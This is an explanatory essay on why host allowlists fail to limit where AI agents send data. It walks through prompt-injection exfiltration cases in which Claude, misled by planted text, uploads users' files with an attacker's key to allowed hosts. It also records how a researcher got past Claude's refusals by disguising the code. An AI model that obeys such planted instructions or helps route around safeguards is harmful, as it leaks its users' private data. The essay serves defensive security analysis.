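# Why host allowlists fail to limit where an AI agent's data goes

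## Agents, private data and lists of allowed hosts

A host allowlist (called a "whitelist" in older texts) is a list of the machines or services on a network that a program may contact, written as names such as api.example.com. Requests to any other host are blocked. Companies that sell AI agents use these lists to stop attackers from tricking an agent into sending private data elsewhere. The lists protect less than they appear to, because a request to an allowed host can still deliver data to an account or customer area that the attacker controls.

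An agent is a language model that uses tools to do things such as run code, fetch web pages, read mail or call online services. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents that write and run software. The ordinary Claude chat product also runs code when a user asks for a spreadsheet or a chart. Agents like these are useful largely because they can access their users' private data. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, even a command running inside the product's sandbox can by default read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. Credentials are secrets, such as API keys and session tokens, that a service uses to identify which account a request belongs to.

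### How planted text becomes a leak

A language model receives all its input as one sequence of text, including the user's request, web pages and emails. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. An attacker can therefore plant text in something the agent will read, and the agent may follow it as an instruction. Willison named this attack prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also works by mixing trusted and untrusted material.

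OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example in which a developer asks Codex to fix a bug reported in an issue on GitHub, the code-hosting service. The issue includes a command, presented as a step for reproducing the bug. When Codex runs it, the command sends the developer's latest commit message to an outside server. Leaking a commit message would do little harm, but a password could be leaked the same way. Sending private data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration.

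Willison names three conditions that together make such a theft possible: the agent has access to private data, it reads text that an attacker could have written, and it can communicate with the outside. The theft fails if any one is missing. But the first two are usually the reason for having the agent. An assistant that sorts a mailbox must read private mail, and anybody can send it a message.

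Developers have had real success in making models ignore planted instructions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that, on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, and attackers who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded in 5–6% of cases. In August 2026, Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* reported on a test that Anthropic had commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the later models Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode, in which a separate model reviews risky actions. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that any such reviewer could catch a software package whose ordinary-looking setup instructions call for a second, malicious package.

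Some attacks also give the model very little reason for suspicion. In an internal exercise in February 2026, Anthropic had a researcher email an employee a ready-made task to paste into Claude Code. The task's setup steps included a request to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction had come from the user, so a filter looking for text that contradicts the user's wishes would have found nothing. Anthropic's engineers concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have worked: file boundaries that keep the credentials out of reach, and network controls that block the upload whatever its reason.

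That leaves the third condition, a way to send data out, which Willison considers generally the easiest to remove. Cutting off network access altogether removes it. *Create and edit files with Claude*, Anthropic's help page for code execution in the chat product, recommends that cautious organisations start with network access off. It also says that Claude is most powerful with network access, because it can then install software packages and fetch current data. A host allowlist is a compromise that lets the agent connect only to named hosts.

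### The parts of a web request

What a list of hosts can and cannot control depends on what a web request contains. Suppose a company called Harbour keeps its documents with an online storage service, and its agent uploads a file to this invented address:

`https://api.example.com/v1/workspaces/harbour/files?label=march`

| Part | In this example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Host | `api.example.com` | Names the machine or service to contact |
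| Path | `/v1/workspaces/harbour/files` | Picks out a place on that service, here the file store of one customer |
| Query | `label=march` | Passes extra details as named values |
| Method | POST | States the kind of request: GET asks for something, POST hands something over |
| Headers | File type, name of the sending program | Carry information about the request |
| Credential | Harbour's API key, inside a header | Tells the service whose account the request belongs to |
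| Body | The document itself | Holds the content |

Harbour's area is a tenant, which is one customer's separate space on a shared service. The credential usually travels in the Authorization header, though some services use another, such as X-Api-Key. The private data in this example is in the body, but it could also be in the path or query, so a request that looks like a plain page fetch can carry data out. Willison lists image loading and links that the user clicks among the ways an agent's output can leak.

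With https, the sender encrypts the request. A program that relays the traffic needs the host's address to connect, but it cannot read the path, the credential or the body unless somebody has set it up to decrypt them.

### Where the list sits and how it decides

Most agent products enforce the host allowlist with a sandbox and an egress proxy. The sandbox is a closed-off environment where the agent's commands run, with no direct route to the network. Outgoing traffic has to pass through the egress proxy, a program that applies the allowlist. Without the sandbox, commands could bypass the proxy.

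According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, each sandboxed command on Linux runs in its own network space with no connection to the user's network; on a Mac, the operating system blocks nearly every connection except the one to the proxy. The proxy runs on the same computer but outside the sandbox. To contact api.example.com, a command requests a connection from the proxy, which compares the hostname with the lists of allowed and denied domains. If the name is on the allowed list, the proxy looks up its network address, refuses the connection if the name leads only to the user's own machine or a similar local address, and otherwise passes the traffic through. An allowed entry with no port number opens every port on that host. By default the proxy does not decrypt the traffic it relays, so it checks only the first of the parts in the table above.

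If the host's name is not on the list, the outcome depends on the settings. Claude Code can ask the user, who may allow the host for the session or permanently. In auto mode, Claude attaches the names of the hosts it needs to the command, a second model reviews the command and the names, and any approval lasts only until the command ends. Under a strict allowlist, the proxy refuses the connection without asking anyone, and the command receives an error. One argument for the strict setting is Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of the permission prompts they saw.

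When a chat product displays an agent's answer as a web page, the user's browser fetches any images in it, and those requests don't go through the agent's proxy. The website can also send the browser its own list of hosts from which images may be loaded.

### How current products expose their lists

PromptArmor, a security firm that has found several leaks in agent products, reports in its guide *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) that every major vendor offered some form of allowlist by May 2026. The defaults differ considerably.

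In the Claude chat product, owners of Team and Enterprise organisations choose among four network settings: no access, package managers only, package managers plus domains the owner adds, or everything except a legal blocklist. Package managers are tools that download ready-made software components. Individual subscribers can reach approved sources by default, while Enterprise customers have no network access until an owner turns it on. Anthropic's help page gives conflicting defaults for Team plans, with network access off in one passage and on for package managers in another. Most of the sixteen names on the approved list belong to public stores of software components for languages such as Python, JavaScript and Rust. The rest include github.com and api.anthropic.com, the address of Anthropic's programming interface. Connectors, which link Claude to outside tools and data through a standard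 called the Model Context Protocol, work under every network setting.

On a user's own machine, Claude Code starts with an empty list, which the user fills through a setting called `allowedDomains` or by answering prompts. The sandbox that enforces this list is off by default and covers only shell commands. Anthropic notes that `allowedDomains` does not limit Claude's built-in tool for fetching web pages, which follows separate permission rules. For sessions that run on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic's *Cloud environments* describes a text field that takes one domain per line, in addition to a default list that the user can untick. A wildcard entry such as `*.example.com` admits every subdomain. This list does not apply to traffic to GitHub and to connectors, which takes other routes.

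OpenAI's cloud version of Codex runs setup scripts with full internet access, then runs the agent with none unless the user has enabled it. A user who enables it can start with an empty allowlist, a preset called "Common dependencies", or unrestricted access. The preset contains 71 domains, including github.com, google.com, azure.com and microsoft.com. Users can also limit requests to the methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which do not normally upload data.

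On a user's own computer, Codex also starts without network access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate network settings, and it is easy to turn on only one. The first turns the network on and, by itself, gives commands unrestricted access. The second starts the proxy that applies the host rules. In these rules, an exact name matches only itself, `*.example.com` matches subdomains but not `example.com`, and `**.example.com` matches both. A rule that denies a host always overrides one that allows it.

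GitHub's *Customize the agent firewall* describes a similar approach for its Copilot cloud agent, with a firewall that is on by default because of the risk of data exfiltration and a recommended list for downloading components. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the same sort of policy for its own staff's use of Codex, with a managed list of expected destinations and required approval for unfamiliar ones.

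### The promise

A person who fills in one of these lists probably assumes that data can go only to parties they trust. Vendors have encouraged that assumption. Anthropic promised in *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced the Claude Code sandbox, that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". PromptArmor calls the allowlist the primary defence against exfiltration over the web, reasoning that a theft will probably fail if the agent cannot reach a domain the attacker controls. Anthropic's engineers write that they too used to think of the list as a "destination filter".

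The reference documentation is worded more carefully. OpenAI's *Permissions*, which covers Codex on a user's own machine, says that the rules constrain where traffic can go and "do not determine whether an allowed destination is trustworthy". The Anthropic documentation makes the user responsible for allowing only trusted domains. Both leave the judgement to the person writing the list, and both still treat a domain as either trustworthy or not. Harbour may have excellent reasons to trust the company that runs api.example.com, but that company's other customers are at the same address, and Harbour has no reason to trust them.

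Web developers made a similar assumption years earlier with Content Security Policy (CSP), a rule that a website sends to tell the browser where it may load scripts, images and other resources from. Traditionally, the rule is a list of hosts, and the assumption is that those hosts serve only safe content. *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo et al., 2016) tested this on 26,011 distinct policies from across the web and found that it was false for most of the lists that governed scripts.

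## What the check reads and what decides who receives the data

When Harbour's agent uploads a document, the egress proxy uses the host to decide whether the request may leave. The storage service then uses the credential, path and query to determine whose file store receives the document. A host allowlist controls only the proxy's decision.

### One upload, followed through the proxy

For https traffic, a sandboxed command sends the proxy a CONNECT request to open a tunnel to another machine. The request's target consists of only a host and a port number, according to MDN's page *CONNECT request method*. The proxy finds api.example.com on Harbour's list and opens the tunnel. It then forwards data in both directions without examining it.

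The command and the storage service now set up encryption through the tunnel. The command then sends the upload itself, with its path, API key and document. The service decrypts the request, identifies the key as Harbour's, confirms that Harbour owns the workspace in the path, and files the document there, where Harbour's staff can open it.

Suppose instead that the agent has followed a planted instruction to use the key and workspace of a stranger who has an account with the same storage service. The CONNECT request is identical to the first one, so the proxy opens the tunnel as before. The service matches the key to the stranger's account, confirms that the stranger owns the workspace, and stores Harbour's document there, so the leak requires no break-in. An outside party told Anthropic about a leak of this kind in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, where the allowed host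 was Anthropic's own api.anthropic.com.

The key doesn't always decide who receives the data. On some services, the path can point to a public page or a shared folder, or a value in the query can set who may view a file. An email service takes the recipient's address from the request body. The proxy doesn't check any of these parts of the request.

### The condition a host list would have to meet

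The mismatch is easier to pin down with a few symbols. Let L be the list of allowed hosts. Let T be the set of parties that Harbour trusts with its data, which includes Harbour itself and the suppliers it has chosen. For any request q, let h(q) be its host and W(q) its recipients, meaning everyone who can read the data after the agent has sent it, whether at once or months later. A person who fills in the list wants this to be true of every request the agent could send:

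**h(q) ∈ L ⇒ W(q) ⊆ T**

In words, if the host is on the list, then everyone who can read the data is trusted.

The left side depends only on the host, so it makes sense to group requests by host. Let R(h) be everyone whom some request to host h could reach, found by combining the recipients W(q) of all the requests that h accepts. Harbour's wish then comes to the same thing as a condition on each entry in the list:

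**for every h ∈ L, R(h) ⊆ T**

An allowlist fails to limit who receives the data if even one listed host can deliver it to an outsider. Any service with open sign-up can do this, because an attacker can become a customer and get a valid key. The attacker doesn't need to steal a key from Harbour and only has to include their own in the planted text.

The upload with Harbour's key and the upload with the stranger's key go to the same host, so any rule based on the host alone must allow both or block both. Choosing the hosts more carefully therefore doesn't solve the problem as long as Harbour needs the service.

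Harbour trusts itself, its payroll supplier, its storage company and the company that hosts its code, so all four are in T.

| Entry in L | Who can have an account | R(h): everyone a request could reach | Within T? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `files.harbour.example` | Harbour's staff | Harbour | Yes |
| `harbour.payroll.example` | Harbour's staff, on a server that the supplier runs for Harbour alone | Harbour and the payroll supplier | Yes |
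| `api.example.com` | Anyone who signs up | Harbour, the storage company and all its other customers | No |
| `code.example.org` | Anyone who signs up | Harbour, the code-hosting company and, through public projects, everybody | No |

With only the first two entries, the condition holds whatever the agent does. Planted text might make the agent put salary data in the wrong folder, but nobody outside T could read it. This assumes that neither server passes requests on to other machines. If one did, R(h) would have to include the people behind those machines too. Adding api.example.com breaks the condition, even though Harbour trusts the company that runs it, and removing code.example.org afterwards would not restore the condition.

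Real lists resemble the bottom half of this table. Docker's *Network policies*, which documents the software company's sandboxes for agents, has a sample policy "for strict control" that allows four entries for stores of software packages, plus github.com. The page warns that allowing a broad domain like github.com also allows the content that users post there, and that agents could leak data through the domain.

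The condition covers every request the agent could send, including ones it would almost never send, because Harbour needs the list only when an attacker is in effect choosing the request. The attacker will choose one whose recipients include the attacker. Such requests may be rare, because planted instructions now rarely succeed against the best models, but the list adds no protection against the ones that remain.

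### Why the host became the unit of checking

Several parts of the web's infrastructure handle the host separately from the rest of a request, before any private data is sent.

A program that wants to reach api.example.com first has to find its network address, usually by querying the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. The query contains the name but not the path. The program then opens an encrypted connection using TLS, the protocol behind https. Because many websites can share one network address, the opening message normally includes the server's name unencrypted. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues), an internet standard, describes this name as perhaps the most sensitive information that TLS 1.3 still sends unencrypted.

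Proxies received even less information. *Template-Driven HTTP CONNECT Proxying for TCP* (Schwartz, 2024), a draft standard, traces the CONNECT request back to HTTP version 1.1 and describes it as the only method defined up to then for relaying ordinary internet connections over HTTP. The request gives the proxy a host and a port, so the proxy can make rules about hosts and ports. MDN advises anyone who runs such a proxy to restrict it to known ports or a list of safe targets, and gives the example of spammers relaying email through a carelessly configured proxy. Checking the host and port suits that danger because the harm comes from contacting the wrong machine, but it doesn't stop an agent from leaking data to a stranger's account on an allowed machine.

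Browsers apply a similar rule, the same-origin policy, which stops scripts on one website from reading data that belongs to another. PortSwigger, which makes web security testing tools, defines an origin in *Same-origin policy (SOP)* as the combination of scheme (such as https), domain and port. Pages that differ only in path therefore have the same origin. *The Web Origin Concept* (2011), the IETF standard that defines the idea, notes that browsers often use the origin as the scope of authority or privilege, and gives the purpose as keeping malicious site operators from interfering with benign sites. Web developers who learned security this way probably found it natural to treat a host as a single party. But the policy only separates one site from another, so it doesn't stop a customer of a storage service from reading data that somebody else has just put in that customer's workspace.

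When traffic is encrypted, a program relaying it can check little more than the host. According to McCanna's *Inspecting Claude Code's Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying*, an observer of https traffic can still see the server's name, the network addresses at both ends, the timing and volume of the traffic, and the DNS lookups that came before it. McCanna ran a script to extract the server names from a recording of Claude fetching a page from example.com. The output lists api.anthropic.com with a count of eight. The script could not have identified the Anthropic account used for each connection, because the credential is encrypted.

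A proxy that does not decrypt traffic can't even distinguish reading from writing. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that when a Codex user limits requests to the methods that normally only fetch data, the proxy disables SOCKS5, another way of tunnelling traffic, because it can't check whether traffic inside an encrypted tunnel is read-only.

The host name may also become harder to read. The standard by Rescorla and colleagues lets a program encrypt the server's name too, so an observer can see which provider the program is contacting but not which site behind that provider. They expect this to break some existing uses of the readable name, and say organisations may respond by switching the feature off or decrypting the traffic. An egress proxy still gets a name from the CONNECT request, because the program must supply one to get a tunnel.

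Encryption is only part of the explanation, because some of these proxies decrypt traffic. By default, Docker's proxy decrypts https traffic and encrypts it again with its own certificate, partly so that it can insert credentials for certain services. Its policy rules still cover only hosts, ports and ranges of network addresses, and the filtering doesn't inspect content, according to the documentation. Claude Code has an experimental setting that also makes its proxy decrypt traffic. Commands can then use a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real credential on the way out, but the setting adds no content filtering, according to Anthropic's documentation. The placeholder keeps Harbour's key out of an attacker's hands but doesn't block a key that the attacker has supplied. In both products, the path and the credential can be readable at the proxy, but the allowlist can't include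 rules about them.

### Confinement and the confused deputy

Lampson described the underlying problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), decades before there were AI agents. He considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The program needs the data to do its work, but the customer wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson calls the task of constraining the program the confinement problem.

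Lampson lists ways such a program could leak data. It could remember the data until its owner next calls it, or write the data to a permanent file in the owner's directory for the owner to collect later. The theft from Harbour resembles the second leak because the agent makes a permitted write, on a shared system, to a place that belongs to someone else. Lampson also observes that a customer whose data has leaked will generally have no sign of it. Anthropic's engineers report the same difficulty with agents, since after a theft the log contains only a successful, authorised API call.

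One sufficient rule is total isolation, in which a confined program may not call any other program. Lampson rejects this as impractical and proposes instead that any program a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined too. Harbour can't confine a storage company's servers, so under this rule it would have to trust them. Lampson defines a trusted program as one that the customer believes will not leak the data or help a confined program leak it.

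Some channels out of confinement have a legitimate purpose. Lampson's example is the bill, which the program's owner has to receive but which could contain encoded stolen data. The solution is for the customer to determine what goes into the channel. For Harbour's uploads, this would mean that Harbour sets the key and the workspace and the agent cannot change them. Anthropic took roughly this approach when it repaired Cowork.

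*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) explains how a permission granted for one purpose can be used for another. Its example comes from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into runnable form, kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could also tell the compiler where to put debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

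Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and no way to specify which one it was using. The code for writing debugging output was correct when written but became wrong when the staff added the permission. To notice this, they would have had to check every case where the compiler wrote a file. Tymshare first tried a mechanism for switching between the two authorities, but some applications needed more than two. The rules for opening a file became so complicated that Hardy once counted fourteen "ands" and "ors" in them.

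Hardy blames a design in which one mechanism names the file and another authorises writing to it. The alternative is a capability, a single token that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user without permission to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

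*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from the security vendor Semgrep, applies Hardy's story to AI agents and predicts that they will make confused deputies more common. The host allowlist fits this pattern well. It permits sending to api.example.com, but the key and the path, which may come from planted text, determine who receives the data. The match isn't exact, because Tymshare's compiler overwrote the billing file using only its own permission, whereas Harbour's agent uses a stranger's key for the last step. The agent misuses its permission to read Harbour's files and to get past the proxy.

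Anthropic's engineers reached a similar view in 2026, after the Cowork leak. They now suggest that the list "may be better conceptualized as a capability grant", meaning that an attacker can use every function an agent can reach through a listed domain. Allowing api.anthropic.com had allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. In the notation above, adding h to the list grants every request that h accepts, so data can reach anyone in R(h).

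Calling an allowlist entry a "capability" can mislead, because each of Hardy's capabilities covers only one file, for somebody who has a reason to write to it. An allowlist entry permits everything the service can do, for any account, including functions the operator adds later. It is closer to the compiler's permission to write anywhere in its directory than to the capability Hardy wanted to replace that permission with.

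### Whether a reputable operator makes a host safe

Harbour might reply that it lists only well-run companies. The company that runs api.example.com has a security team, passes its audits and forbids customers to store stolen data. On this view, allowlists fail only when their hosts are chosen carelessly.

Even if the storage company would never read or sell Harbour's files, and so meets the first part of Lampson's definition, it fails the second because it will help a misled agent to leak data. When anything arrives with a valid key, the company stores it in the workspace that the key's owner has chosen. Better staff or stricter audits wouldn't change this, because it is the service the company sells to every customer.

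The company would struggle to spot the thefts. Anthropic was about as well placed as a company could be to do so with Cowork, because it made the agent, ran the receiving service and had good reason to protect its users. Even so, its engineers write that their servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from one by any other client of the API. Only the virtual machine on the user's computer had the information needed to tell a key issued for that session from one planted in a file. Harbour's storage company has less to go on, as it doesn't make the agent and sees only a customer uploading a document to the customer's own workspace. It can close the thief's account if Harbour complains, but Harbour would have to notice the theft first, and by then the thief has the document.

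An operator's reputation matters a good deal when nobody else can get an account. For the payroll server in the table, the supplier is the only outside party in R(h), so Harbour only has to decide whether it trusts the supplier. When anyone can sign up, trusting the operator gives little assurance about who can receive the data. Docker advises its users to "Only allow domains you trust with your data". Someone who trusts GitHub as a company could follow that advice, list github.com, and open a route to all of GitHub's users.

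### Correct checks and faulty ones

All of this assumes that the proxy works. A faulty proxy can let data reach a server that the list should have excluded. In October, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported such a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a tool for running code in isolation. Such faults can be hard to repair, but everyone can agree that a repaired proxy would enforce the list as written. In Harbour's case, the proxy already does that, and a stranger still got the document through a host on the list.

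Anthropic's account of the Cowork leak is inconsistent on this point. Anthropic writes that the sandbox "worked perfectly", but a few paragraphs later it says that the custom allowlist proxy failed, and cites this as evidence that custom components are weaker than well-tested ones. That may well be true in general, but this leak is poor evidence for it. A flawless proxy from the most experienced supplier would also have let the files through if it had been given the same list and told to check only the host.

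## Sending data to a stranger's account on an allowed service

In account substitution, planted text gives the agent a credential for the attacker's account on an allowlisted service, as in the theft of Harbour's document. The best-documented examples involve Anthropic's products, whose allowlists included the company's API at api.anthropic.com.

### The upload from Claude's chat product

In 2025 Anthropic began to let the code that Claude runs in its chat product make network requests. That October, in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, security researcher Johann Rehberger published the list of hosts that the default setting, "Package managers only", allowed. The list was short, but its first entry was api.anthropic.com. Every customer of Anthropic's API uses that address, including any attacker who opens an account.

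Rehberger first thought of having Claude send stolen text to the attacker's account as chat messages, but the Files API turned out to be more effective. Developers use it to upload a file once and refer to it in later requests to Claude. According to Anthropic's *Files API* documentation, each file belongs to a workspace, and any API key with access to that workspace can use the file. The key used to upload a file therefore determines who can read it.

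In Rehberger's demonstration, a user asks Claude to summarise a document that contains planted instructions. Claude follows them and searches past chats to fetch the user's latest conversation. It saves the conversation as a file in the sandbox and runs a short program that uploads the file with an API key from the document. The file then appears in the attacker's account.

| Component | Information it had | What it did |
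|---|---|---|
| Claude | The user's request, plus a document with planted instructions and a key | Followed the instructions |
| Egress proxy | The host, api.anthropic.com | Found the host on the list and let the request through |
| Files API | A file and a valid key for the attacker's account | Stored the file in the attacker's workspace |
| User | Claude's on-screen summary of its actions | Could have stopped Claude, if watching closely |

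Only Claude had access to both the user's request and information about where the key came from. The attack worked on Rehberger's first try, but Claude then refused for some time, apparently because the key was readable in the text. Encoding the key did not reliably prevent the refusals. Rehberger eventually got past them by making the code look more ordinary.

Rehberger put the limit at 30 MB per file and noted that an attacker could upload several files. The Files API documentation now gives 500 MB, as Anthropic did while the service was in beta. Rehberger's number may come from the help page for the chat product, which limits uploads and downloads to 30 MB. Either limit is more than enough for a conversation, a contract or a customer list.

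The Files API does not let users download files they have uploaded, but this hardly protects the victim, because the attacker can attach the file to a message and ask Claude what it contains. The victim cannot delete the file because they have no access to the attacker's workspace. Organisations can have Anthropic log uploads made with their keys, but this upload used the attacker's key, so it would presumably appear in the attacker's log rather than the victim's.

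Rehberger suggested that Anthropic make the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic closed his report as out of scope, then acknowledged five days later that this had been a mistake.

### The same route in Claude Cowork

In January 2026 Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, which works on files in a folder on the user's computer. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that the same upload worked in Cowork. Cowork ran its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. It blocked the machine's connections to almost every host but allowed connections to api.anthropic.com.

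In PromptArmor's example, a user has a folder of confidential property files and uploads a Word document that appears to be a "skill", a file of reusable instructions for Claude. The document also contains instructions in text too small and pale to notice. When the user asks Claude to analyze the folder, Claude uploads the largest file, a loan estimate with financial figures and parts of social security numbers, to the attacker's account. Cowork does not ask for approval at any point.

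PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for this demonstration. In a second test, a user developing a software tool gave the more resistant Opus 4.5 a malicious integration guide, and the model then uploaded customer records by the same route.

The chat product still had the problem in March 2026. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) describes a link that opened a new Claude chat with hidden instructions already in the text box. When the user pressed Enter, Claude searched past conversations for sensitive material and uploaded it with the attacker's key. The attack needed only default features and no connectors. Anthropic fixed the flaw that hid the instructions, but the report, last updated in late May, lists the upload route among the issues that Anthropic was still addressing. All three reports are researchers' demonstrations, and none describes a theft from a real user.

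### A proxy that accepts only one token

At the end of May 2026, Anthropic explained how it had fixed Cowork. It put a proxy inside the virtual machine to intercept requests to api.anthropic.com. The proxy passes on only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine for its session, so it rejects any request that uses a different key supplied in planted text.

The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to find the credential. According to Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*, an outside analysis of the product, it does this with its own temporary certificate for api.anthropic.com. A command in the virtual machine then sets up encryption with the proxy instead of Anthropic's servers. The proxy reads the request, encrypts it again and sends it on.

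In the notation used earlier, let c(q) be the credential that a request q carries, and let s be the session's token. The proxy enforces this rule:

**h(q) = api.anthropic.com ⇒ c(q) = s**

Before the repair, R(api.anthropic.com) included everyone with an Anthropic account. Under the rule, it includes only Anthropic and whoever can read the user's own account, as long as Anthropic's servers don't pass the data on to anyone else.

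That proviso is the reason for the second part of the repair. Some services will fetch a web address for a caller, which is known as server-side fetch. A request could carry the right token and still have Anthropic's servers fetch an attacker's address with private data written into it. The proxy therefore also blocks headers that would enable server-side fetch. Anthropic does not name these headers, but one may be `anthropic-beta`, which switches on API features still in testing.

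Anthropic's servers already look up the owner of every key, but they cannot do this check because they cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from other programs' requests. Anthropic could have Cowork label its requests, but a planted instruction could make Claude write a program that omits the label. Everything that leaves the virtual machine comes from a Cowork session, so the proxy there can check each request for the expected token.

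The proxy runs in the same virtual machine as the agent's code, so code that took complete control of the machine might be able to disable it. Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's virtual machine and says that the two outside the machine's operating system would survive such a takeover. The proxy is presumably not one of those two. If it failed, Anthropic's servers would accept the attacker's key as they did before.

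According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, Cowork sessions now run on Anthropic's own servers by default, and only existing desktop installations still use the local virtual machine. The cloud sandbox holds only session tokens that expire within hours, and all traffic leaves through a proxy outside it. That proxy is a better place for a token check, because code inside the sandbox cannot reconfigure or bypass it, and it handles only traffic from Anthropic's sandboxes. Anthropic does not say in the overview whether the proxy rejects other customers' keys.

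A vendor could also take its own host off the sandbox's list. Cowork's virtual machine originally needed api.anthropic.com because the whole agent ran inside it, including the part that sends requests to the model. Anthropic later moved that part out because any failure of the virtual machine had made Cowork unusable. The code that remains inside probably needs to contact Anthropic much less. Anthropic seems to have taken its host off the list in the government edition of the desktop app. Anthropic's *Security and data handling* notes that, in versions before 2.37337.0, sandboxed tools could reach the service's own address even if an administrator had left the allowlist empty.

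### Three conditions for account substitution

Nothing about the attack is peculiar to Anthropic. PromptArmor warns that any service that accepts authenticated writes can leak data "if the attacker can supply the credentials". A listed service is open to account substitution if it meets three conditions:

1. The service accepts writes, meaning that it stores data a caller sends and lets the account's owner read it.
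2. Anyone can open an account, so an attacker can get a valid credential without stealing one.
3. The caller chooses the credential, because nothing between the agent and the service insists on a particular one.

This route works only if all three conditions hold, in which case R(h) contains everyone who has an account or is willing to open one.

| Listed service | Accepts writes | Anyone can open an account | Caller chooses the credential | Open to account substitution |
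|---|---|---|---|---|
| api.anthropic.com, before the repair | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| api.anthropic.com, through Cowork's new proxy | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Harbour's payroll server | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A read-only copy of a public package store | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| github.com | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon's S3 storage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Harbour can usually learn about the first two conditions from the operator's website. The third depends on how Harbour's agent connects to the network, and it is the only one Harbour can change if the agent has to write to a service with open sign-up.

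An attacker who uses their own key takes some risk, because the operator can look up the account behind it, but a free account may reveal little about its owner.

### Code hosts and package stores

Services that meet all three conditions are common on real allowlists. Docker's *Policies* describes a ready-made policy for its agent sandboxes, called "Balanced", that allows AI providers' APIs, package managers, code hosts and container image registries. The AI providers' APIs are the same kind of service as api.anthropic.com, so an operator should check whether each one stores files for its customers.

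An agent that works on software often needs access to github.com to download code. The same address accepts uploads, called pushes, and anyone can open a free account. Git pushes with whatever credential it is given. An attacker could therefore get the agent to push Harbour's files to the attacker's own repository by planting text that contains a GitHub token and instructions to use it. If the attacker makes the repository private, nobody at Harbour would come across the files by chance.

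Package stores are easier to overlook because most people only download from them. But npm, the main store for JavaScript components, lets anyone with a free account publish a package. PromptArmor notes that planted text could make an agent publish private data in a package that the attacker can access. Here the first condition is the easiest to remove. Codex can be set to permit only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which should block publication but still allow ordinary downloads, as long as the proxy can read the method. This setting would not suit an agent whose job includes pushing code.

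### Cloud storage

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out storage in units called buckets through its S3 service. AWS warns that a developer could bring personal credentials into the company's network and use them to move company data to a personal bucket. A misled agent with an attacker's key would move data out in the same way, and a host allowlist would stop neither.

AWS addresses this with a rule at the point where a company's private network connects to AWS services, requiring both the caller's credential and the bucket to belong to the company's own organisation. Checking the credential alone would not be enough, because an attacker could give Harbour's credentials permission to write to the attacker's bucket, and the agent could then send the document there with Harbour's own key. Anthropic's token check works for the Files API because the key determines the workspace, but in S3 the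 recipient also depends on the bucket specified in the request.

The rule covers only requests that pass through that connection, and companies usually need exceptions to it, such as for a business partner's buckets. AWS advises companies to specify the partner's account number as well as the bucket's name, because if the partner deleted the bucket, a stranger could create a new one with the same name.

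AWS also sells a sandbox for code written by agents, the AgentCore Code Interpreter. Its Sandbox mode cuts the code off from the internet but leaves S3 reachable. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* reports that code in this mode could read from and write to buckets owned by other organisations. The code did not need an account key. Public buckets accepted requests without a credential, and for private ones the code could use a pre-signed URL, a link that grants temporary permission to read or write a particular item. An attacker can create such links for their own bucket and include them in planted text. Claude was suspicious of the API key in Rehberger's document, but a model or filter looking for keys might well overlook a long URL.

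Sonrai Security does not call this a vulnerability. AWS designed the sandbox to reach S3 and cannot know which buckets each customer needs, so tightening access for everyone could break legitimate uses. Sonrai advises customers to run the sandbox inside a private network they control, with a rule that names the permitted buckets.

### Hosts that the repair leaves open

According to Pluto Security's *Claude Cowork security*, the inspection Anthropic added to Cowork applies only to api.anthropic.com, although the built-in list on Team and Enterprise plans also includes pypi.org, github.com, npmjs.org and a few other hosts. The proxy relays traffic to GitHub, npm and PyPI, the main repository for Python packages, without decrypting it, so it cannot tell whether a push uses the user's GitHub token or a stranger's. Rehberger had suspected from the start that other hosts on Claude's default list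 would allow similar thefts.

Extending the check to those hosts would require decrypting their traffic and identifying which credentials to accept. Anthropic already decrypts all outgoing traffic in Managed Agents, its service for running customers' agents in the cloud, as Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* (2026) found by examining the certificates. Identifying the right credentials is harder. Anthropic issues Cowork's session token itself, so the proxy can check for that exact token. But GitHub issues its own tokens, and one person may have several for different projects. Somebody would have to specify which ones are legitimate, where each service puts its credential, and whether anything else in the request affects who receives the data.

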